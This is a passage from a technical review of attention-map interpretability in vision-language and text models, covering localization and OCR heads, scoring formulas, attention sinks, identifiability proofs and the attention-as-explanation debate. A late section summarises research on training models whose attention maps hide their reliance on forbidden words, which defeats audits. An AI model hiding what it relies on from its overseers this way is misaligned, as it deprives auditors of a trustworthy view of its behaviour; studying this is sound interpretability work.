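$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(C_i)\log P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_k |C_k|}$$

A lower $H$ is better. If twelve marked patches form one block, $H$ is 0. If they form groups of six, three and three, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and $H$ is 1.5 with base-2 logarithms.

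For each of 1,000 photographs, Kang and colleagues selected the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that passed the first criterion, then counted how often each head was selected. A few heads appeared far more often than the rest. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head (14, 24) came first and (14, 13) second. The top three stayed the same when the researchers varied the number of heads selected per photograph from one to fourteen, and the selection was also stable when they changed the cut-off for the attention sum.

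Kang and colleagues compared each head's map with a human-made outline of the object and found that the maps of heads chosen more often also overlapped more with the object. Among heads chosen for at least 1% of the photographs, the rank correlation was above 0.7 in every model they tested. This result is more interesting than a high score in FiVL because neither criterion for choosing heads uses the object's true location, whereas FiVL uses the outline to compute its score.

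To draw a box, Kang and colleagues add the smoothed maps of the top three heads, keep the patches above the mean, and fit a rectangle around the largest group. A box counts as correct if its intersection with the true box is at least half the area of their union. By this measure, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 86.5% right on RefCOCO's validation set. Shikra-7B, a model fine-tuned to output locations, got 87.0%, and the best earlier method without such training got 65.0%. For a pixel-level mask, they pass the box to a separate segmentation model, which outlines the object the heads have located.

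The percentage of correct boxes depends heavily on how the heads are selected. The next table gives it for LLaVA-1.5-13B, first with the same three heads for all photographs and then with three heads chosen for each photograph.

| Criterion | Same heads throughout | Heads chosen per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sum only | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Spatial entropy only | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Both | 87.2 | 67.4 |

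Choosing the tidiest maps for each photograph lowers the score by about 20 points, because a map can have one neat blob in the wrong place. Picking the most convincing of many maps by eye carries the same risk, and the person choosing may also be biased by already knowing where the object is.

FiVL and Kang and colleagues' localization study both analysed LLaVA-1.5-7B, but FiVL's two heads, (10, 6) and (14, 11), are not the localization study's top two. The choice of query token might explain the difference, since FiVL measures attention from the word itself and Kang and colleagues measure it from the last token of the phrase. Counting heads from zero in one study and from one in the other would not explain it. Whatever the reason, which heads are identified as matching words to objects depends on the scoring method.

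### OCR heads and a disagreement about overlap

Text inside an image makes the target more precise, because each character has a known position. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for optical character recognition (OCR) heads. They rendered long texts as sets of 2 to 12 images, hid a passkey or a sentence in them, and asked the model to retrieve it. A head scores a hit when the model writes a token of the correct answer and the head's most-attended token is a patch that overlaps the answer's location. If this happens for two digits of the passkey 1234, with one token per digit, the head's OCR score is 0.5. An OCR head must score above 0.1 on average and in at least 10% of 1,200 test cases.

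Baek and colleagues modelled this on retrieval heads, which earlier work had found in text-only language models. A retrieval head attends to a word in a long text as the model copies that word into its answer. They concluded that OCR heads, which work with pictures of words, are distinct from retrieval heads. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, and got 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 for InternVL2-8B.

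The first of these figures represents more overlap than it appears to. Two sets of equal size that share half their members have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.33. Baek and colleagues also found on average 91% more heads active with images than with text. With that difference in size, the similarity cannot exceed about 0.52, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. The InternVL2 figure is low even after allowing for these effects.

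The OCR score is also easier to earn than the retrieval score, which counts a hit only when the attended word is the word the model writes. The OCR score counts attention to any image patch that contains part of the answer, so a head that stays fixed on the "1" scores a hit for all four digits of 1234. This may partly explain why so many more heads qualified.

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, used a stricter match and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas, and counted a hit only if the most-attended token was a patch showing the text the model was writing at that moment. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the top 20 OCR heads and the top 20 text retrieval heads shared 13 heads for text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the overlaps were 15, 15 and 13. Sharing 15 heads out of 20 gives a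 Jaccard similarity of 0.6.

The studies differ in model size, task and scoring, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the stricter match is the fairer comparison, and it suggests that a model reads text in an image largely with heads that also copy from ordinary text. Huangfu and colleagues also tested how repeatable such rankings are. In three models specialised for OCR, they ranked the heads on two non-overlapping sets of images, and at least 19 of the top 20 heads were the same every time.

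### A general scoring formula

Most of these scores are variations on one calculation. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* writes the score of head $h$ in layer $l$ as

$$\Theta_{l,h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{t \in Q_s} \Phi_{j \in K_s}\big[\alpha_{l,h}(t,j)\big], \qquad \bar{\Theta}_{l,h} = \Omega_{s \in S}\big[\Theta_{l,h}(s)\big]$$

For each sample $s$, an image with its text, $Q_s$ is the set of query tokens and $K_s$ is the set of target tokens, such as the patches inside the object's box. $\alpha_{l,h}(t,j)$ is the attention weight from query token $t$ to token $j$. The function $\Phi$ turns the weights on the target into one number per query token, and the formula averages these numbers over the query tokens. Then $\Omega$ combines the results for all samples $S$, either by averaging them or by counting how often the head ranks near the top.

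Two choices for $\Phi$ are common. The region sum adds up the weights on the target. The most-attended-patch score is 1 if the token with the largest weight lies in the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target covers three patches. Head A puts 0.10 on each of them and 0.15 on one patch outside, and spreads the remaining 0.55 thinly over the other tokens. Head B puts 0.12 on one target patch and nothing on the other two, and spreads the remaining 0.88 over the other tokens, with at most 0.05 on each.

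| | Region sum | Most-attended-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.12 | 1 |

Head A gives the target two and a half times as much attention as head B does, but ranking the heads by their most-attended patch puts head B first. Summing attention over the target region is also biased, because a large target receives more attention than a small one even from a head that attends evenly to the whole image.

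The published methods differ in the other choices too:

| Heads | Query tokens | Score for one sample | Across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual heads | The answer digit | Weight on the whole image, adjusted for concentration and layer | Average |
| FiVL's heads | The word that names the object | Rank correlation with a mask | Average |
| Localization heads | Last token of the phrase | Attention sum, then spatial entropy | Count of selections |
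| OCR heads | Tokens of the answer | Most-attended patch | Average |

Localization heads fit the formula only loosely, because selecting them doesn't involve a target region. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* compares several versions of the score by switching off the heads that each version ranks highest, and finds that the choice of query token matters most.

### High scores for the wrong reason

Some image tokens are attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention whatever the question. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) points out that these can be mistaken for visual evidence when we rely on scores based on the size and concentration of attention. For example, suppose a head always puts half its attention on one corner patch and almost none on the rest of the image. Its attention sum of 0.5 is well above the cut-off, and its spatial entropy is 0, the best possible value, because only one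 patch is bright.

Kang and colleagues argue that counting selections over 1,000 photographs keeps only heads that follow the text. But the count would not exclude a head that attends to the same corner of every photograph. The comparison with human outlines is better evidence that their top heads don't do this, because a fixed corner patch could not produce correct boxes for more than 80% of photographs.

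A more direct check is to change the text and see whether the attention moves. *Beyond Static Cropping* compares a head's attention with and without a question. Gandikota and Bau use this check to select their gaze heads, which are heads whose attention shifts as the model describes one region after another.

Attention that follows the text to the right object may still have little effect on what the model writes. Kang and colleagues asked three models to write the box coordinates for the longer phrases of a related dataset. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 2.9% right, while boxes drawn from three of its attention heads were right 82.3% of the time. So for at least 79 phrases in 100, the box from the heads was right and the written answer was wrong. The other two models showed similar gaps, with 1.5% against 65.2% and 5.3% against 84.3%.

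The scores may be this low partly because the models are not used to writing coordinates, and LLaVA might have described the same objects correctly in a sentence. Kang and colleagues suggest that localization heads support ordinary text generation only indirectly. They did not switch the heads off to measure that support. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* later ran this test on its own visual retrieval heads.

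## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large contribution

LLaVA-1.5's localization heads could mark the right object while the model wrote the wrong coordinates. This can happen because an attention weight is only one factor in the calculation that produces a word, and the other factors can shrink, cancel or override its effect.

### Value vectors differ in size and direction

A head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output for token $i$ as

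$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the head has converted it to the size of the residual stream. They propose measuring the length of each term, $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone. This measure is value-weighted attention.

Suppose a head gives a patch of sky a weight of 0.8 and a patch on the bird a weight of 0.2. If the sky's vector has length 0.1 and the bird's has length 2, the sky contributes 0.08 and the bird 0.4. The attention map shows the sky four times as bright as the bird, but the bird contributes five times as much.

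Kobayashi and colleagues checked how often this matters in BERT, a text encoder with 144 heads. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths averaged a modest 22% of their mean. The large mismatches between weight and contribution were in a few kinds of token. The marker that separates two passages received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. A word with ten times the weight of another would therefore usually still contribute more.

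In *See What You Are Told*, Kang and colleagues applied the same measure to image tokens. Some patches attract high attention weights whatever the text is about, but they contributed much less to the text tokens' residual streams than other patches did.

A token with a small attention weight can also make a large contribution. In *Focus Matters*, Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026) studied the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B in the layers where attention is most concentrated. They took the quarter of image tokens with the least attention and replaced their value vectors with the image's average. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 45.0% to 30.8%, while doing the same to a random quarter lowered it to 39.6%. The overall accuracy score for objects barely changed, from 74.2 to 74.1. So the least-attended tokens had affected the captions, mostly for the worse.

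Value-weighted attention still ignores direction. If one patch contributes (0.4, 0) and another (−0.3, 0), the head's output is (0.1, 0). Both patches get high scores, although the second mostly cancels the first. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each token by how far its contribution extends in the direction of the total update. In this example the scores are 0.4 and −0.3, and the method sets the negative score to zero. To isolate what is specific to each token, the method also subtracts the average contribution of all image tokens from each image token's contribution, and does the same for text tokens.

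A bright patch on a raw attention map therefore need not contribute more to the head's output than a dim one. The map still shows the head's attention weights correctly.

### The weights must sum to one

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when the input contains nothing relevant to the head, such as when a head that detects birds processes a picture of a car. The head can still produce an output near zero by putting that weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

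Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a one-layer model needs an attention sink to perform one particular task accurately. The task is to output the average of the preceding tokens at one trigger token, and zero everywhere else. As the model's error approaches zero, its attention weight on the token that marks the start of the sequence must approach 1 at every position except the trigger.

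The proof is by contradiction. If the head left a fixed share of its weight on content tokens at positions where it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be close to zero. But a token has the same value vector whichever token attends to it, so the average the head computes at the trigger would also be close to zero. With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that weight concentrates on the starting token at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also constructed a head that solves the task exactly with no weight on the starting token, by replacing the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one.

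Concentrated attention is not always idle, though. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derive a bound for a head that puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight on one token and produces an output no longer than $\delta$. If no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, that token's vector $v_s$ satisfies

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

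With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 2$, the length is at most 0.21. If the vector is longer than that, the head must be adding something. In DINOv2, a family of vision encoders, Fesser and colleagues found both cases, which have similar attention maps and can be told apart only by the value vectors. Some heads concentrated on tokens with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while others concentrated on tokens with full-length vectors and so added much the same content to every patch.

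The sum-to-one rule also makes the total weight on the image depend on the length of the sequence, since every new text token takes a share. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* uses this total to reflect how much visual information contributes to a model's reasoning. If a head gives every token the same score and 576 of the 640 tokens in the prompt are image tokens, it puts 90% of its weight on the image at first and 65% after the model has written 250 tokens. A falling total could therefore mean that the model is using the image less, or only that the sequence has grown longer.

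A high attention weight on a token doesn't by itself show that the token is useful to the head. Changes in the weights are still informative. If a head's weight shifts from the starting token to the bird when the question mentions a bird, the requirement that weights sum to one doesn't by itself explain the shift.

Value-weighted attention corrects for the idle case in a model that is already trained. Other corrections change the model. To make models easier to compress, *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) proposes gated attention and a clipped softmax, which can produce weights of exactly zero. Both changes require training a model with the new design.

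### Tokens mix as they pass through the layers

Layers mix information between tokens, so a head can put a large weight on the token at the bird's position without using information about the bird.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT still came from its own word. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. Yet a simple learned transformation could match 93% of the final vectors to the right word in the sentence. A vector can therefore contain a lot of information from other words and still be matched to its own.

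Image tokens behave similarly. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) chose photographs in which LLaVA-1.5 could name a small object but could no longer name it once they covered it with noise. They then left the photograph intact and replaced selected image tokens with an average token at the language model's input. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's description no longer mentioned the object.

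| Tokens replaced | Average number | Object no longer named |
|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33% |
| The object's own and those next to them | 33.4 | 72% |
| Random | 40 | 2% |

In two thirds of cases, then, the model could name the object without any of the tokens at its position, because the neighbouring tokens held enough information about it. But the result for random tokens shows that the information stays mostly nearby, so a map that highlights the right part of the image is usually a reasonable guide to where the content is, though it is a poor guide to exactly which patches hold it.

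An image token's position may also be a better guide to its content in some layers and models than in others. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) looked for directions in the image tokens' vectors that respond to particular objects. These directions became rarer from the early to the middle layers of the language model, then more common again in the late layers of Gemma and LLaVA, but not Qwen. One possible explanation is that the middle layers spread information about objects over many directions.

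Mixing also carries image content into the text. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an officer's cap is the key evidence for Qwen3-VL's answer. When they count only direct contributions, the cap ranks 164th of 176 image patches. The strongest single path through words the model wrote earlier brings it up to 51st, and adding up all the paths brings it to 2nd. Much of the cap's influence passed through words such as "wearing" and "badge", so part of the attention weight on those words is indirectly weight on the image.

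Their method puts the direct scores between all pairs of tokens into a matrix $\hat{W}$ and adds up paths of every length:

$$R = \gamma\hat{W} + \gamma^2\hat{W}^2 + \gamma^3\hat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma\hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the weight given to longer paths. The sum is finite because information only moves forward, so no path is longer than the sequence. Rollout also multiplies matrices to follow indirect paths, but it uses raw attention weights, which leave out the value vectors. To compare methods, Yuan and colleagues removed image tokens in order of their scores and tracked how likely the model's original response remained. The likelihood falls faster when the ranking is faithful, so a smaller area under the likelihood curve is better. On MMStar, a set of visual reasoning questions, the area was 0.352 for their method and 0.439 for rollout.

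Another option is to limit the mixing. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a training objective that ties each image token to words describing its own patch. This could make maps of the newly trained model easier to read, but it can't correct maps of an existing model.

### Different weights can give the same output

Suppose a head's value vectors are single numbers, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The output is 2 with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and also with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Everything after this head would be the same in both cases, even though the middle token is the brightest in the first attention map and the dimmest in the second.

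Brunner and colleagues call a head's attention weights identifiable if its output determines them uniquely, and they proved that for long inputs the weights are normally not identifiable. The output is a weighted sum of $n$ vectors that span at most $d_v$ dimensions, where $d_v$ is the length of a value vector. If $n > d_v$, some of the vectors are combinations of others, so weight can shift among them without changing the sum. The weights must still add up to 1, which adds one more constraint, so the condition becomes $n > d_v + 1$. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough shift never makes one negative. Value vectors in LLaVA-1.5-7B have 128 entries, so for the last token of a 640-token prompt there are at least 640 − 128 − 1 = 511 independent ways to shift the weights.

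If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, there can be very little room for such shifts. The other weights are already close to zero and can only rise, so the other tokens' vectors would have to combine to match the vector of the token that loses weight. The argument is therefore weakest for the sharply focused heads that people most like to show.

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) found a gap in the proof. A head can't produce every set of weights, because it computes them from queries and keys of limited length. For each film review in a sample, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative sets of weights. The head could not have produced any of these sets for the whole review. They still concluded that the weights are not guaranteed to be unique.

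The proof undermines the claim that the head would have produced a different output if it had attended elsewhere. It doesn't cast doubt on which weights the head used in a given run. It also doesn't show that a trained model would give the same answer with very different weights. Researchers have tested that by altering the weights.

Brunner and colleagues' correction, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. In BERT it removed the middle-layer peak on the marker between passages, a token that Kobayashi and colleagues had found to contribute little. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, use a variant whose weights still sum to 1, and argue that it restores attention's explanatory role. In the example above, both sets of weights become ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, so the corrected weights depend only on the output.

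They are wrong to argue that the corrected weights are never negative. For the same three tokens, weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96 become about −0.14, 0.33 and 0.80. The corrected weights are also harder to read as a map of where the head attended. For example, the head that put 0.6 on the middle token now appears to weight all three alike.

### The rest of the network

Even an exact account of one head's output does not explain the answer, because other heads add to the same residual stream. If one head raises the model's score for "red" and another lowers it by the same amount, the two effects cancel, but neither head's attention map shows this.

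Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their measure to the residual connection and the accompanying rescaling step. They found that, in BERT-style models, exchanging information between tokens changed the vectors less than earlier work had assumed. The feed-forward network can then strengthen some of what attention brought in and weaken the rest. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) includes these effects in the same kind of map. The feed-forward network may also add knowledge from training, which attention weights on the image do not show.

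So a head's map may describe that head's part correctly, but it can't establish why the model gave its answer. To give more influence to the heads that matter more, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies each head's attention to the image by an estimate of that head's effect on the output before combining the maps. Yuan and colleagues go further and set the balance between image and text in their final map by intervention rather than from attention. They blank out all the image tokens, all the text tokens, and both together, measure how much less likely the response becomes, and rescale the scores to match.

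### What the weights record exactly

Defenders of attention maps can reply that the weights are the numbers the head used to mix its inputs, not estimates. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) limits the claim to one layer, saying that the weights determine what each earlier token's value vector contributes to the current token's output "at that layer". The objections above apply when people go further and treat the weights as a proxy for what the whole model is focusing on.

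If a head gives the bird's patch a weight of 0.0001 and no value vector is longer than 2, the patch contributes at most 0.0002 through that head. A large weight does not guarantee a large contribution, because the token's value vector may be close to zero. For a single head at a single step, a very small weight is therefore stronger evidence of a small contribution than a large weight is of a large one. Information about the bird may still have reached the answer through another head, or through a word token whose representation already included the bird's colour.

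## Experiments that replace the attention weights

Brunner and colleagues' proof covers a single head's output, not a trained model's answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) replaced the attention weights in trained text models with very different ones, and the predictions often barely changed. Papers on vision-language models still cite the dispute that followed, although its main experiments used only text.

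### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace's main models were small. A bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, produced a vector for each word. One attention layer weighted these vectors and added them up, and an output layer turned the sum into a prediction. Most tasks were two-way choices, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital note belongs to a patient with diabetes. The rest involved answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

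Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They compared the weights with the prediction's gradient with respect to each word and with leave-one-out, the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they are unrelated. For negative film reviews from IMDb, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out.

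Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a long review contains many words that hardly matter, and that the ranking among those words is mostly noise, which lowers τ. But the noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and on all but one dataset those two agreed considerably better than attention and leave-one-out did.

The results depended heavily on what came before the attention layer. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, attention matched the gradients much more closely:

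| Texts | τ with LSTM | τ with words processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes on acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

In the simpler model, the vector for "waste" represents only that word. The LSTM, like the layers of a transformer, first mixes in information from the surrounding words.

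Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. In one negative review, where the attention map highlighted "waste", the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found many texts in which one word had a large weight and shuffling still made little difference, though not every dataset showed this pattern.

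They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar\alpha), \qquad \bar\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$$

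KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For a text of two words, changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a JSD of 0.37. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. In the review with "waste", the new weights highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction was almost unchanged.

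Notes from patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights on these notes changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes reveal the diagnosis, so the model has to attend to them.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights as it learns its other parameters, so no model produced the weights inserted afterwards. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which left them a lot of freedom because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, whose weights all feed into one number. Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides "an explanation; not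 the explanation", so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the two-way classification tasks. The simplest was to train a model whose attention weights are always equal. This lowered F1 (an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against missed cases) only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news articles. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the newsgroup and news datasets because a task that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains the output. That is a fair experimental choice, but someone looking at a heatmap from the newsgroup model couldn't tell that equal weights would have worked almost as well.

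Next they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied a great deal for notes from patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those notes less surprising. The weights were fairly stable for a set of short film-review sentences.

The third test was to train a whole adversarial model, with one set of parameters for all texts. Its training objective rewarded predictions close to the original model's and attention weights far from the original's:

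$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversarial model, $b$ is the original, and TVD measures the difference between their predictions. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the two models' attention weights further apart. Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight adversarial models with an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 and about the same F1 as the originals, and conclude that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate.

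Their full results for IMDb are less reassuring. With a larger $\lambda$, the JSD was 0.615, near the maximum, and F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original model. A properly trained model can therefore distribute its attention very differently and classify film reviews just as well. On the diabetes notes, a JSD of 0.646 came with a drop in F1 to 0.690, so whether attention can change this much without hurting performance depends on the task.

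The last test used a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. Its attention weights were fixed in advance, and only the rest of the model was trained. The table shows its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
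| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself, and on two datasets the adversarial weights were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something about which words matter.

The test shows that the original weights fall on words that are informative on their own, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. The adversarial LSTM may have moved the useful information into the vectors of other words and attended to those vectors. Its weights would then be a poor guide to the informative words but would still accurately show which vectors the model used.

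### Erasing the items with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights rank the attention layer's input vectors by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

Their main models, whose last attention layer weighted sentences, sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp by rating. Erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed only 9% of decisions on Yahoo, 14% on IMDb, and 10% on both Amazon and Yelp. An unchanged decision doesn't prove that the erased sentence had no influence, because a question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic.

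Serrano and Smith therefore erased attention weights one after another until the model's decision flipped, and compared several orders of erasure. A good ranking of the weights by importance should need few erasures. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by each weight's gradient often did better. In every model with an encoder that mixes information across words, the gradient order flipped the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models that attend over hundreds of words, the decision often flipped only after they had erased the weights on a large share of the words and reached the very small ones.

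Two of Serrano and Smith's findings favour attention. In models without an encoder, far fewer erasures were enough to flip a decision, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. In 14 of 24 models, erasing only the item with the largest weight flipped more decisions than erasing only the item with the largest gradient. The weights were therefore a reasonable guide to one important item but a worse guide to the full set that the decision depended on. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

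### Training a model to hide what it uses

The weights in an adversarial search never appear in a real attention map, as Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, point out. They instead trained models whose own maps are misleading. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "he" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_i\Big)$$

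Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of forbidden words and $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on word $i$. The penalty is 2.3λ if the forbidden words get 0.9 of the attention, and 0.01λ if they get 0.01. The model can still use these words with little penalty if it keeps the weight on them low.

The table compares ordinary models with penalised ones. The column "Words removed" gives the accuracy of models trained without access to the forbidden words, and the attention columns give the total weight on those words.

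| Model and task | Words removed | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention | Penalised accuracy | Penalised attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, physician or surgeon | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| BERT, gender of a biography's subject | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| BERT, film reviews with an added sentence | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | under 0.01% |
| LSTM, film reviews with an added sentence | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |

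In the film-review task, every word of the review was forbidden, and the only other text was an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. BERT kept its accuracy while giving the review almost no attention, but the LSTM lost most of its advantage over guessing. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to stay accurate while giving the forbidden words so little attention.

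They found two ways the models used the forbidden words while giving them little attention. In the gender task, the LSTM copied information from the forbidden words into neighbouring vectors, and it still got over 99% right after they set the weights on the forbidden words to zero. A model that attends directly to separate word vectors can't copy information this way, so it made the forbidden words' vectors much longer, which offset their small weights. Kobayashi and colleagues' value-weighted attention would help to reveal the long vectors, but it would miss the copied information.

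Pruthi and colleagues also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students, 50 for each kind of attention map, and asked whether gender had influenced the prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and for none of the penalised model's, although both models relied on gender. Their ratings of how well the highlights captured the reasons for a prediction were 3.00 out of 4 for the ordinary model and 2.67 for the penalised one. Three judges is a small sample, but the result is unsurprising because the penalised model's maps no longer highlighted the gender words.

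### What each argument needs

Jain and Wallace's argument from adversarial weights assumes that an explanation must be exclusive. If "waste" explains the prediction, then a map that highlights "was" shouldn't produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject that premise, partly by appealing to definitions on which an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision, so two different maps can both be good explanations. Jain and Wallace meant something stricter: an explanation must identify the words responsible for the output. On that meaning, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that adversarial weights exist and should worry anyone who wants one faithful explanation from attention.

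The objection that no model produced the swapped weights is a good reason not to treat the adversarial maps as rival explanations. It is weaker against the shuffling experiment, which is an intervention on a trained model. If the prediction for a text hardly changes when the largest weight moves to random words, then that prediction doesn't depend much on where the largest weight falls, however the model learned its weights. But this conclusion applies only to individual texts and can't support a general claim that attention is not explanation, because shuffling did change the predictions for patients with diabetes.

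Pruthi and colleagues argue that attention maps are unsafe for auditing a model. This claim needs less evidence than either side's, because they only have to show that a developer could train a model to produce misleading maps. They leave open whether the maps of ordinarily trained models are misleading.

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the papers that followed and found no consensus, partly because researchers used different tasks, models and definitions. The correlation test, which both sides had accepted, was also in doubt, because Neely and colleagues had compared attention with several established explanation methods and found only slight agreement between any of them. Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that expecting attention to agree with another method assumes the other method is nearly right. *Attention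 Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still reported no definitive theoretical support for either side.

### What carries over to vision-language models

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned LSTM text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. In such a classifier, all information about the text reaches the output through one set of weights. In a VLM, other heads can carry the same information, so if shuffling one head's weights left the answer unchanged, that would be weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it was in Jain and Wallace's models.

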